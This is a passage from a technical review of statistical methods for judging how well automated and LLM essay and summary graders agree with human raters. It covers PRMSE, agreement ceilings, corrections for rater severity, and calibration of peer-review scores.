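When the same two people rate every output, a difference in their severity inflates the PRMSE. Suppose one rater in the example is 0.6 points harsher than the other. This constant difference does not affect the variance of their mean ratings, but it raises the average squared difference between their ratings from 0.8 to 1.16, which raises the estimate of V from 0.4 to 0.58. If everything else stays the same, the PRMSE rises from 0.70 to 0.82, although the judge is no better. Removing the difference in severity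 before calculating V brings the PRMSE back to 0.70. This is why Loukina and colleagues advise checking that both sets of ratings have similar means and variances, and it is a good reason to correct for severity when using PRMSE.

### How high agreement can go

Another option is to leave the agreement statistic alone and calculate the highest value it could reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives two such ceilings from reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. The *theoretical ceiling* is for a judge that predicts every true score perfectly:

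theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of the label)

The *human-like ceiling* is for a judge with as much random error as one human rater:

human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the label)

In the running example, the two-rater mean has a reliability of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and a single rating has 0.6. The theoretical ceiling is therefore 0.87 and the human-like ceiling is 0.67. Both are above the correlation between the two humans, which is 0.60. These ceilings apply to the correlation, but Uto shows that they also hold approximately for QWK if the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the labels. In simulations with two raters and an eleven-point scale, this approximation was off by 0.005 on average.

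Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public essay benchmarks. ASAP has eight sets of English essays, and ELLIPSE has essays by learners of English, each with six scores. Both benchmarks have two raters per essay. The table compares the ceilings with the results of a standard grader based on BERT, an older language model that Uto trained on the scored essays, and of the best published graders in the study. The published graders' figures come from slightly different set-ups.

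| Benchmark | QWK between humans | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT grader | Stronger published grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | .754 | .805 | .926 | .752 | .817 |
| ELLIPSE | .501 | .577 | .816 | .538 | .685 |

A QWK of .685 would look poor on ASAP, but on ELLIPSE it is well above the score expected of another human rater. It can still be improved, though a developer who treated human agreement as the limit would overlook this.

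The same reasoning applies to judges that agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 language models with human annotators whose average kappa with each other was 0.801. It called four models "super-consistent", with kappas between 0.804 and 0.813. A judge needs only slightly less random error than a typical rater to score this high, so the result is weak evidence that the judge is right.

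Ceilings depend on how many people rated each item. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of 140 speech samples. Their average was almost free of random error, so the theoretical ceiling was 0.99. The formula for the human-like ceiling gave 0.60, close to the 0.62 measured by comparing individual raters with the consensus.

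Studies calculate the ceiling in different ways. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) describes the reliability of the average rating as the upper bound on a model's correlation with that average. Under Uto's assumptions, the upper bound is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.75, the first method gives a ceiling of 0.75 and the second gives 0.87, so a good judge could exceed 0.75 without anything being wrong.

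Uto gives no confidence intervals for the ceilings and warns that the ceilings are too high if raters are biased in the same direction. A judge that scored every essay correctly would then fall short of the calculated ceiling, while a judge with the raters' bias could still reach it.

### Correcting a judge's error rates for human mistakes

With labels such as correct and incorrect, developers often want to know what share of a system's answers are right. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its acceptance rate can be converted into this share:

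share of right answers = (acceptance rate − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20)

An acceptance rate of 62% would mean that 70% of the answers are right. This calculation uses the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, which may take as many labels as the judge saves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight language models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Compared with having people check a random sample of answers, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5%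 of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap between the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers.

Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average gap between judge and human labels on a small sample and uses it to correct the judge's average on the rest, without modelling the judge's error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They restrict the error rates to ranges calculated from the human-labelled sample, which prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that treated outputs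 separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. An appendix by Choi and colleagues drops this assumption. Let *a* be the share of all answers that are right and that the judge accepts, and let *b* be the share that are wrong and that the judge accepts. Suppose that humans accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the judge's errors and the humans' errors are independent once we know whether an answer is right, then

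share accepted by both = 0.9a + 0.1b

share accepted by the judge only = 0.1a + 0.9b

The four coefficients form a matrix, and inverting it gives *a* and *b* from the two observed shares. For example, if half of the answers are right, and the judge and the humans both accept 37% of the answers while the judge alone accepts 13%, then

a = (0.9 × 0.37 − 0.1 × 0.13) / 0.8 = 0.40

b = (0.9 × 0.13 − 0.1 × 0.37) / 0.8 = 0.10

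The judge accepts 80% of right answers (0.40 / 0.50) and 20% of wrong ones (0.10 / 0.50), so it judges 80% of answers correctly. However, it agrees with the human labels on only 74% of answers.

This requires knowing the humans' error rates, and any uncertainty in those rates makes the result less certain. Suppose people with these error rates check 2,000 answers from a system that is right half the time, and the developer estimated their error rates from 50 right and 50 wrong answers with trusted labels. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Checking an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to 3.8, while keeping the 2,000 answers and using 500 trusted labels of each kind would reduce it to 1.8. If nobody knows the humans' error rates and each output has only one label, the correction is impossible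 without further assumptions.

### When the judge repeats human mistakes

The matrix correction fails if the judge and the humans tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that half of the answers are right, and that humans are right on 90% of both right and wrong answers. The judge is right on 80% of each and repeats every human mistake. The two then agree on 90% of answers: the 80% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. The correction attributes the disagreement on the other 10% entirely to human error and gives the judge an accuracy of 100%.

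| Share of human mistakes the judge repeats | Agreement with human labels | Corrected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth than the corrected one. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, because a perfect judge would produce the same pattern of agreement. Sometimes an impossible result reveals the problem. If the judge repeated every human mistake and was right on 85% of answers, the correction would give 106%. If it was right on only 75%, the correction would give a plausible 94%.

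PRMSE has the same weakness because its derivation assumes that human errors are unrelated to the judge's scores. In the running example, if the judge's scores had a covariance of 0.05 with the errors in the two-rater means, the calculated PRMSE would still be 0.70, but the judge would predict only 53% of the variance in true scores.

Human raters and an automated judge can easily come to share biases. Raters may look at the judge's score before giving their own, or a developer may train the judge on the same ratings later used to test it. Judges and people may also both overrate long or confident answers. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and language models, therefore treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a persistent shared bias. It estimates the probabilities of both together and updates them as new judgments come in. A developer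 who reports a single corrected accuracy assumes that there is no shared bias.

### Severity and the choice of statistic

Correlations ignore a judge's severity, but PRMSE does not. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, split PRMSE into three parts:

PRMSE = (correlation with true scores)² − penalty for a different mean − penalty for an unsuitable spread

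The penalty for the mean is the squared difference between the judge's mean and the panel's, divided by the variance of true scores. The table applies this penalty to the running example, assuming the judge's scores have the spread that makes PRMSE highest. The QWK values come from the approximation that Uto uses.

| Judge's severity | Correlation with labels | QWK | R² | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
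| Same as the panel | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 points harsher | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 points harsher | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

To correct the correlation for noise in the labels, the developer divides the judge's correlation with one rater by the square root of the correlation between two raters. The corrected correlation still does not reflect severity. In the example, it is 0.84 however harsh the judge is.

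PRMSE combines three kinds of error, so two sets of automated scores with the same PRMSE can affect students' final scores differently. Casabianca and colleagues altered the automated scores for one writing question in an English test taken by 11,532 students. Shifting the mean by more than half a standard deviation reduced the PRMSE from .986 to .661, and adding random noise reduced it to .603. On a scale from 1,150 to 1,950, the students' final scores typically differed from the human-scored results by 2.5 points with the original automated scores, 2.9 after the shift and 7.4 after the noise. The test's scaling can adjust for a question that looks easier than it is, but not for noise. A developer should therefore report the correlation and the difference in means alongside PRMSE.

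### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's study shows how much judges can differ in severity. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results. On the Brazilian essays, the judges ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points, although every judge's correlation with those scores was between .47 and .56. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both correlated .53 with the human scores, but Maverick scored only 40 points below them.

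QWK ranged from .18 to .38 and was partly sensitive to severity. It was .25 for Sonnet 4.6 and .38 for Maverick. But a low QWK does not show that a judge is harsh. Amazon's Nova Lite and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 148 and 147 points below the human scores, yet their QWKs were .18 and .35.

On the English essays, from ASAP, the two trained human raters of each set differed in average severity by 1% of the score range or less, while the judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. Part of this contrast arises because eleven judges naturally span a wider range than two people. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans. On one of these sets, the best judge correlated .69 with a human rater, and the two humans correlated .62 with each other. Correcting for noise in the human ratings gives .69 / √.62 = .88, so a judge can rank essays well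 and still be far too harsh.

Two of the study's predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change which judges agreed best with humans. In a test on essays held out from the severity estimates, 16 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking, but the largest swap was .029 in QWK, and chance could produce one of .107. The test could have missed smaller real effects. Severity matters when a developer uses the scores themselves, for instance with a pass mark, but the study does not show that it matters for choosing between judges by QWK.

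Sunkavalli also expected "silent drift", in which a new version of a model becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with humans stays the same. All five version changes in the study shifted severity, by up to 133 points, but in four of them QWK clearly changed too. A developer who monitored agreement would have noticed most of the changes, but not whether the model had become harsher or more lenient.

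The judges' severity also varied with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because many essays with very high human scores were scored too generously. To avoid this artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human's scores and compared the judges with the other human. The judges were still harsher on better essays in two of the four sets, but not in a third, and the pattern reversed in the set with the longest essays. Subtracting a single severity value from each judge's scores would therefore work better on some sets than on others.

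### Calibrating judges on human scores

Sunkavalli also tested this correction by measuring each judge's average difference from the human scores on a sample of essays, subtracting it from the judge's other scores, and checking the result on another 400 essays.

| Calibration | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 essays | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 essays | 162 |
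| Average difference, 100 essays | 160 |
| Average difference and spread, 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10 essays, and 100 were hardly better than 30. The remaining error was large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average score would have produced an error of about 180. On average, the judges did worse than that before calibration and only modestly better than that afterwards.

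The effect on pass or fail decisions was greater. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human raters but failed with Nova Lite. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result by the human standard.

That standard came from online platforms where students submit practice essays. The dataset gives one pooled score per essay and does not identify the raters, so an analyst can neither estimate the raters' severity nor calculate a PRMSE. Calibration aligns the judges with these raters without correcting any difference between the raters and the examination's official standard. If the raters gave every essay 50 points too many, a calibrated judge would do the same, and none of the figures in the table would change.

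## What changed when labels were corrected: essay scoring and summarization

Many public benchmarks, like the Brazilian essay dataset in Sunkavalli's audit, do not identify their raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, by Longwei Cong and colleagues, notes that very few public summarization benchmarks have repeated ratings from identifiable raters. Some researchers have found or paid for such data, and their studies show what changes when ratings are corrected.

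### A new leader among summarization systems

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected while training language models to write summaries that people prefer. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, QWK between raters ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy.

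The study ranks the systems in three ways. By average rating, the best language model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, and a model trained on human feedback came third. In the second ranking, from a Rasch-type model without rater terms, the human-feedback model moved up to second. In the third, from a Rasch model with a severity value and personal thresholds for each rater, two human-feedback models overtook both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the systems, since some looked strong only because of lenient raters and others looked weak because of harsh ones.

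The analysis does not support this conclusion, because it fitted a separate model to each system's ratings. Each fit has its own zero, usually the average severity of its raters. Suppose two systems both have a quality of 1 on a pass-or-fail scale, but the first has raters who are half a logit harsh and the second has raters who are half a logit lenient. Their pass rates are 62% and 82%. Separate fits set the average severity of each panel to zero and estimate the systems' qualities at 0.5 and 1.5, so the entire difference in severity appears as a difference in quality. Setting the average quality to zero instead would not help, because every system would then have the same average quality. A separate fit can correct for an imbalance within one panel, such as when the harshest rater scored most of the summaries, but it cannot compare one panel with another.

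Separate fits also estimate new thresholds for each rater on each system, which can change a system's estimated quality a lot. If a rater's thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an average score of 4 from that rater implies a quality of about 1.2. If the thresholds are twice as far apart, the same average implies a quality of about 2.0. The higher estimate is right if the rater really avoids the top score, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that many of their threshold estimates come from small samples and may be noisy. Rater 10, whose thresholds were unusually far apart on many systems, was one of the raters of the leading human-feedback model.

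Two other details weaken the explanation that rater severity distorted the raw ranking. The human-feedback model had already moved up one place in the ranking computed without rater terms, so at least that change did not come from correcting for the raters. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater would therefore have lowered every system's average by about the same amount, so most differences in severity would have had little effect on how the systems' plain averages compared.

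Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with a term for each system, but could not estimate it. One likely reason is that the model already had a quality value for each summary, so adding a logit to a system's term and subtracting one from the quality of each of its summaries would leave every prediction unchanged. An analyst could avoid this by dropping the system term, fitting one model to all the summaries with a single severity per rater, and then averaging the estimated qualities by system. The 371 summaries with several raters are probably enough to link the fifteen raters.

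The human-feedback models may still be the best. The paper describes its results as a proof of concept, and it has no outside measure of summary quality that could show which of the three rankings is correct.

### Training judges on corrected scores

Many essay-scoring judges are trained on human scores, so rater effects can also enter the judge. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, studied data from a large writing assessment. They found that automated scores may reproduce rater effects in the training ratings, such as severity and centrality.

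How much rater severity a judge learns depends on which raters score which essays. As Uto explains, a judge trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average score for essays with the same input features. If essays are assigned to raters at random, harsh and lenient scores partly cancel in that average, and differences in severity act as extra noise. If the whole pool of raters is harsh, or if harsh raters receive mostly one kind of essay, the judge learns the harshness.

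In *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores*, Uto and Okano (2021) tried to keep rater effects out of scoring models by training them on corrected scores, a method they first presented in 2020. They used 1,805 school essays on one topic from the ASAP benchmark. Because ASAP does not identify its raters, they hired 38 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the essays. Each essay got about four ratings on a five-point scale, and each person rated about 195 essays.

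These raters had no training and differed widely. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, report that the raters' scores correlated with the original ASAP scores at .37 to .81, averaging .70. The standard Rasch model fitted their ratings poorly, as did a version with separate thresholds for each rater. Both scored 1.00 on a test where values near 0.5 indicate a good fit and values near 0 or 1 a poor one. The generalized model, which also estimates each rater's consistency, scored 0.56.

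Uto and Okano used this generalized model to turn the ratings into corrected scores, then trained several neural networks, including BERT, to predict the corrected score from an essay's text. To test the method, they randomly kept one rating per essay, trained a judge on the result, and repeated this ten times. They compared the ten sets of predictions in all 45 pairs, and did the same for judges trained on raw ratings. For every type of network, the predictions agreed more closely when the judges were trained on corrected scores.

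### Why stability is not accuracy

This experiment measures *stability*, the degree to which a judge's scores stay the same when different raters supply the training labels. *Accuracy* is how close the scores come to the ones the essays deserve. If we measure both as correlations, and if changing the raters only adds random error to the judge's scores, then

accuracy ≤ √stability

An unstable judge therefore cannot be very accurate, while a stable judge may or may not be, depending on what it has learned. Two invented judges show the difference. The first predicts the deserved score plus a random error that changes with every training run and has a quarter of the variance of the deserved scores. The second scores essays only by their length, which correlates .50 with the deserved scores, and its scores never change between training runs.

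| Judge | Stability | Highest possible accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score plus random error | .80 | .89 | .89 |
| Length only | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 |

A developer who compared only stability would choose the second judge.

Some features of the experiment could also raise stability without improving accuracy. With only one rating per essay, the model's estimates shrink toward the average, as in generalizability theory. Predictions with a narrower spread differ by fewer points from one training set to another, even if they rank the essays no better. Uto and Okano also estimated the raters' severity and consistency from all the ratings and reused these values in all ten training sets. A developer who had only one rating per essay could not do this, because the raters would have no essays in common. A preference shared by all 38 raters would be present in every training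 set, so switching among them would not reveal it.

Uto and Okano reported how accurately their judges predicted the model's corrected scores. This shows that a network can learn those scores from the text, which is necessary for the method to work. The results don't establish whether the corrected scores are closer to the deserved scores than a plain average of four ratings.

The stability result is still useful because an examinee's score should not depend on which raters the developer happened to hire, and training a judge on corrected labels reduces that dependence. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, a comparison of essay-scoring methods, adopted this correction for one of its sets of training labels, but only for severity, to keep the model simple.

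### What the same group did next

Later work by Uto's group uses judges to help estimate the rater model. Uto and Aramaki address the linking problem for two groups of raters who have no essays in common. They train a judge on the corrected scores from the first group and have it score the second group's essays. They use only the mean and spread of these predictions to put the second group's estimates on the first group's scale.

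They tested this by splitting the 38 raters and their essays into groups that differed in severity and ability. The table shows the typical error in the second group's ability estimates, averaged over the eight kinds of split. On this scale, abilities have a standard deviation of slightly less than 1.

| Link between the groups | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Five shared examinees | 0.47 |
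| Ten shared examinees | 0.37 |
| Judge's predictions | 0.34 |

The judge did about as well as ten shared examinees. Its predictions for individual essays had a typical error of 0.50, and Uto and Aramaki warn against using them directly in high-stakes examinations. The "true" values in this test were the same model's estimates from the full dataset, so the errors measure how closely the method matches the estimates it would have produced with more ratings.

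This kind of link is risky when testing another judge. If the linking judge favours length and the second group's essays are longer but no better, the link will place that whole group too high. A judge under test that also favours length will then agree with these labels partly because of the shared mistake. Human raters who score essays from both groups are a safer link if they do not share that preference.

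*Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation* (Uto and Ito, 2025) goes further, using automated judges to fill in scores that human raters never gave. In two of the tests, BERT models learned from the existing scores of Japanese students' answers. In the third, GPT-4o, given no training examples, scored answers written by 33 language models. Uto and Ito found that the added scores made ability estimates markedly more accurate, even when most human scores were missing. Here too, accuracy meant closeness to the estimates from the complete set of human scores. The method saves grading work, but it aims to reproduce the scores the human raters would have given.

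Uto's agreement ceilings, by contrast, leave the labels uncorrected. They don't require rater identities, so they work on benchmarks such as ASAP where an analyst cannot fit a rater model.

### Choosing raters compared with correcting them

Cong and colleagues used SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers collected ratings of the same summaries from 17 language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings, then compared the two sets of quality estimates. They repeated the comparison twice, once with only the seven language models with at least 7 billion parameters and once with only the experts as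 human raters.

| Human raters | Judges | Rank correlation of quality estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | .371 |
| All eight | Seven largest | .408 |
| Three experts | Seven largest | .688 |

Removing the smaller judges made little difference, but removing the crowd workers raised the correlation from .408 to .688. Both human models corrected for severity in the same way, so the correction did not make up for the difference between experts and crowd workers.

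The severity correction probably had no effect on these figures. If all eight people rated every summary on every criterion, as the description of the panel suggests, plain averages would have given the same rank correlations.

Random error in the crowd ratings is probably not enough to explain their low correlation with the full panel. For noise alone to reduce a correlation of .688 to .408, the reliability of the eight-person estimates would have to be about .35 or lower. The Rasch model put it at .859. Halo may have inflated that figure, since the model treats a rater's scores on the four criteria as separate evidence. Even so, the gap suggests that the crowd workers fairly consistently based part of their ratings on something different from what the experts used.

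The generalized Rasch model, which gives erratic raters less weight, might have closed some of the gap. But when five people consistently favour one kind of summary and three favour another, no rater model can determine from the ratings which group is right. By default, the larger group has more influence on the estimates. A developer who wants expert judgement must therefore decide to use experts.

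The higher correlation does not prove that the experts were more accurate. Experts and language models might share a preference that crowd workers lack, such as for polished prose. It would also be circular to select raters because they agree with the judges and then test the judges against those raters. Researchers need another basis for choosing raters, such as their training or their performance on items with known answers.

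Developers can also combine selection with correction. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language models that assess essays by second-language learners, selected 12 raters, fitted a Rasch model to their ratings alone, and used the resulting fair scores as the reference. Selecting raters first makes sense because a rater left in the panel influences the estimates for everyone else.

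Cong and colleagues also tested whether the same summaries were hard to rate for people and for automated judges. They measured a summary's difficulty on each criterion as the average gap between the ratings it received and the ratings the model predicted. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty was only .089. It was .092 for the experts and the larger judges, even though their quality estimates agreed fairly well. Consistency with the article was harder for the judges, with 75% of the summaries above the judges' median difficulty on this criterion and 51% above the human median. The reverse was true of coherence, with 35% for the judges and 57% for the humans.

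A developer could use this measure to choose which outputs to send to human raters, such as those whose factual consistency is in doubt. But like fit statistics, it cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### When a large trained pool leaves little to correct

Most of these studies used few raters or untrained ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found large rater effects were uncommon among career raters at large testing companies. In small temporary panels, a few unusual raters can affect many labels.

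Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, measured how much correction could improve scores from a large pool of trained raters. They analysed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's national school-leaving examination, which 221 teachers had scored over five years. Two teachers scored each essay out of 50, and their average normally became the final score. The model treats each score as the sum of the essay's quality, the rater's bias and random error, whose size varies by rater. The researchers then simulated scores from the fitted model to see how much scores would differ from the essay's quality, with and without a correction for bias.

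| Raters per essay | Median error, uncorrected | Median error, corrected | Error exceeded by about 10% of essays, uncorrected | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 4 | 3.33 |

With two raters, the correction reduced the median error by only half a point out of 50, because most of the error came from raters' inconsistency. Still, correcting two ratings reduced the error about as much as adding a third rater. A third rater would have required almost 39,000 more readings for this examination, whereas the correction uses ratings that already exist. Zupanc and Štrumbelj think legal obstacles will probably keep the correction from being used in the examination.

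The estimated biases were probably real habits, not just chance. Teachers' biases in one year correlated between .37 and .55 with their biases in other years, even though the essay topic changed each time. However, the model sets the average bias of the whole pool to zero, on the grounds that it makes no sense to call the consensus of all raters biased. The errors in the table are therefore distances from the pool's consensus.

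Training does not always make rater effects small. The eighteen specialists who graded German essays in Eckes's study were trained, but correcting for their severity still changed the level of about one examinee in six. Zupanc and Štrumbelj review one earlier study that found effects of only 1.26 points on a 100-point scale, and another in which the most lenient raters averaged almost 4 points more than the harshest on a 30-point scale. *Examining the Impacts of Rater Effects in Performance Assessments* (Wind, 2018) found that severity, centrality and misfit substantially affected estimates of student achievement and classification decisions. Developers with trained raters should therefore measure rater effects before deciding not to correct for them.

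### The missing outside check

To find out whether corrected labels are better, a researcher needs some independent evidence of what the work deserves. The main studies compared their corrected scores with something else:

| Study | Comparison for the corrected scores |
|---|---|
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | Raw averages and a Rasch-type model without rater terms |
| Uto and Okano | Predictions from judges trained on other samples of the same ratings |
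| Uto and Aramaki | The same model's estimates from the full dataset |
| Cong and colleagues | Quality estimates from language-model judges |
| Zupanc and Štrumbelj | Essay quality simulated from the fitted model |

None of the five comparisons uses an independent criterion. Some researchers have planted known biases in the ratings. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, for example, researchers told one rater to become harsher every day and another to become more lenient. Those instructions make it possible to check the model's severity estimates, but not whether the essay scores are right.

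Researchers could check the corrected scores without collecting new ratings. The 1,805 essays that the 38 crowd workers rated also have their original ASAP scores, which different raters assigned using the same scoring guide. Uto and Aramaki used those scores to describe how much the crowd workers varied. Researchers could also correlate the original scores with the plain average of the crowd ratings and with the corrected scores. A higher correlation for the corrected scores would show that correction brings the labels closer to a second panel's judgement, though this check could not detect a mistake that both panels make.

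## Correcting reviewers' and interviewers' scores

The Slovenian teachers in Zupanc and Štrumbelj's study read about 350 essays each, which is plenty for estimating a rater's habits. Reviewers of scientific papers give us much less data. At the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 1,474 reviewers scored 1,678 papers, and most reviewers had four (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Job interviewers may see only a handful of candidates, and often nobody else scores the same interview.

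Assignment is also far from random, because reviewers bid for papers they would like to read and organisers match papers to expertise. A reviewer's low average may therefore also come from working in a field where reviewers score strictly. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Having reviewers from different fields score the same papers could link the fields, but few people are qualified to review in several of them.

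Essay raters share a scoring guide, but reviewers have to decide for themselves how to weigh novelty against rigour, and they do it differently. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated how ICLR reviewers as a group weight the separate criteria. In a simplified simulation, replacing each overall rating with the one implied by this common weighting changed 16% of the decisions, though some reviewers may have had good reasons to depart from the common weighting.

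### An additive model, step by step

Most calibration models for peer review treat a score as a sum, as a G-study does:

score = quality + reviewer's offset + remainder

The offset is positive for a lenient reviewer and negative for a harsh one. It is in points on the original scale, unlike severity in a Rasch model. The remainder corresponds to the residual in a G-study.

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, choose the qualities and offsets that make the squared remainders as small as possible. An invented example with three grant proposals shows how this works. Each assessor scores two of them:

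| Proposal | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C | Plain average | After one round | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | – | 70 | 65 | 68.75 | 70 |
| Q | 56 | 76 | – | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| R | – | 72 | 62 | 67 | 63.25 | 62 |

1. Take each proposal's plain average as its provisional quality.
2. Estimate each assessor's offset as the average gap between the assessor's scores and the provisional qualities. This gives −7.5 for A, +7.5 for B and 0 for C.
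3. Subtract the offsets from the scores and average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. The offsets end at −10, +10 and 0.

The plain averages put R first and P last, although A preferred P to Q, B preferred Q to R, and C preferred P to R. The calibrated values restore the order P, Q, R, which matches all three preferences. MacKay and colleagues solve the equations directly, which gives the same answer. As in a Rasch model, the data cannot determine the zero point, so they set the average offset to zero, and the assessors must score enough items in common to link them all.

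MacKay and colleagues add a weight for confidence. Each assessor states an uncertainty for each score, and the score is weighted by one over the uncertainty squared, so a score given as accurate to 5 points counts four times as much as one given as accurate to 10. They warn that this rewards overconfident assessors.

In their simulation, 15 assessors shared 3,000 items, and the assessors' offsets varied as widely as the items' quality. Plain averages of two scores were off by about 10 points out of 100. Calibration reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, while plain averaging needed more than six assessors to do as well. Confidence weights removed about one more point. However, each assessor scored hundreds of items, and the offsets were additive, as calibration assumes.

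### A grant competition with two scores per proposal

MacKay and colleagues also tried the method on data adapted from a university's internal competition, in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals and the top ten received money. Each proposal had two scores, which the university had simply averaged. Calibration would have replaced four of the ten winners, and calibration with confidence weights would have replaced five. Without the weights, the estimated offsets ranged from −21 to +15 points.

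The data could not show which list was best. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra parameters, put plain averaging slightly ahead, but the gap was too small to mean much and changed with the assumptions. This is unsurprising, since the calibration model estimates 53 independent quantities from 86 scores. Even if we accept the calibrated values, only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better design, and that no later calculation can substitute for one.

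### What calibration achieved at NeurIPS 2014

NeurIPS has long calibrated its reviewers' scores. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), a blog post Lawrence wrote while chairing the conference with Cortes, traces the practice to a model John Platt built in 2002. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, saw the raw and corrected scores side by side and used both.

Because each reviewer scored so few papers, the 2014 model needed to estimate offsets cautiously. It treated the offsets as normally distributed around zero and estimated their variance. Cortes and Lawrence report variances of 1.28 for the papers, 0.24 for the reviewers' offsets and 1.27 for the remainder. Suppose a reviewer scores four papers an average of one point below their quality. Under these variances, the best estimate of the offset is only −0.43, because four harsh scores can easily occur by chance.

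Cruder corrections can do harm. John Langford, a chair of the ICML conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah's *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, 2018). One possible reason is that each reviewer scores only a few papers. Under the NeurIPS variances, even when papers are assigned at random, subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores helps only if each reviewer has at least 12 papers.

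Lawrence does not say how many decisions the corrected scores changed, but an experiment at the same conference suggests that the effect was small. Two independent committees reviewed a random tenth of the papers. They disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment, which again found that about half of the accepted papers would change.

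The table compares the correlation between the committees' average scores with the value that the fitted variances imply for three reviewers per paper.

| Scores | Implied correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Calibrated | 0.75 | 0.55 |

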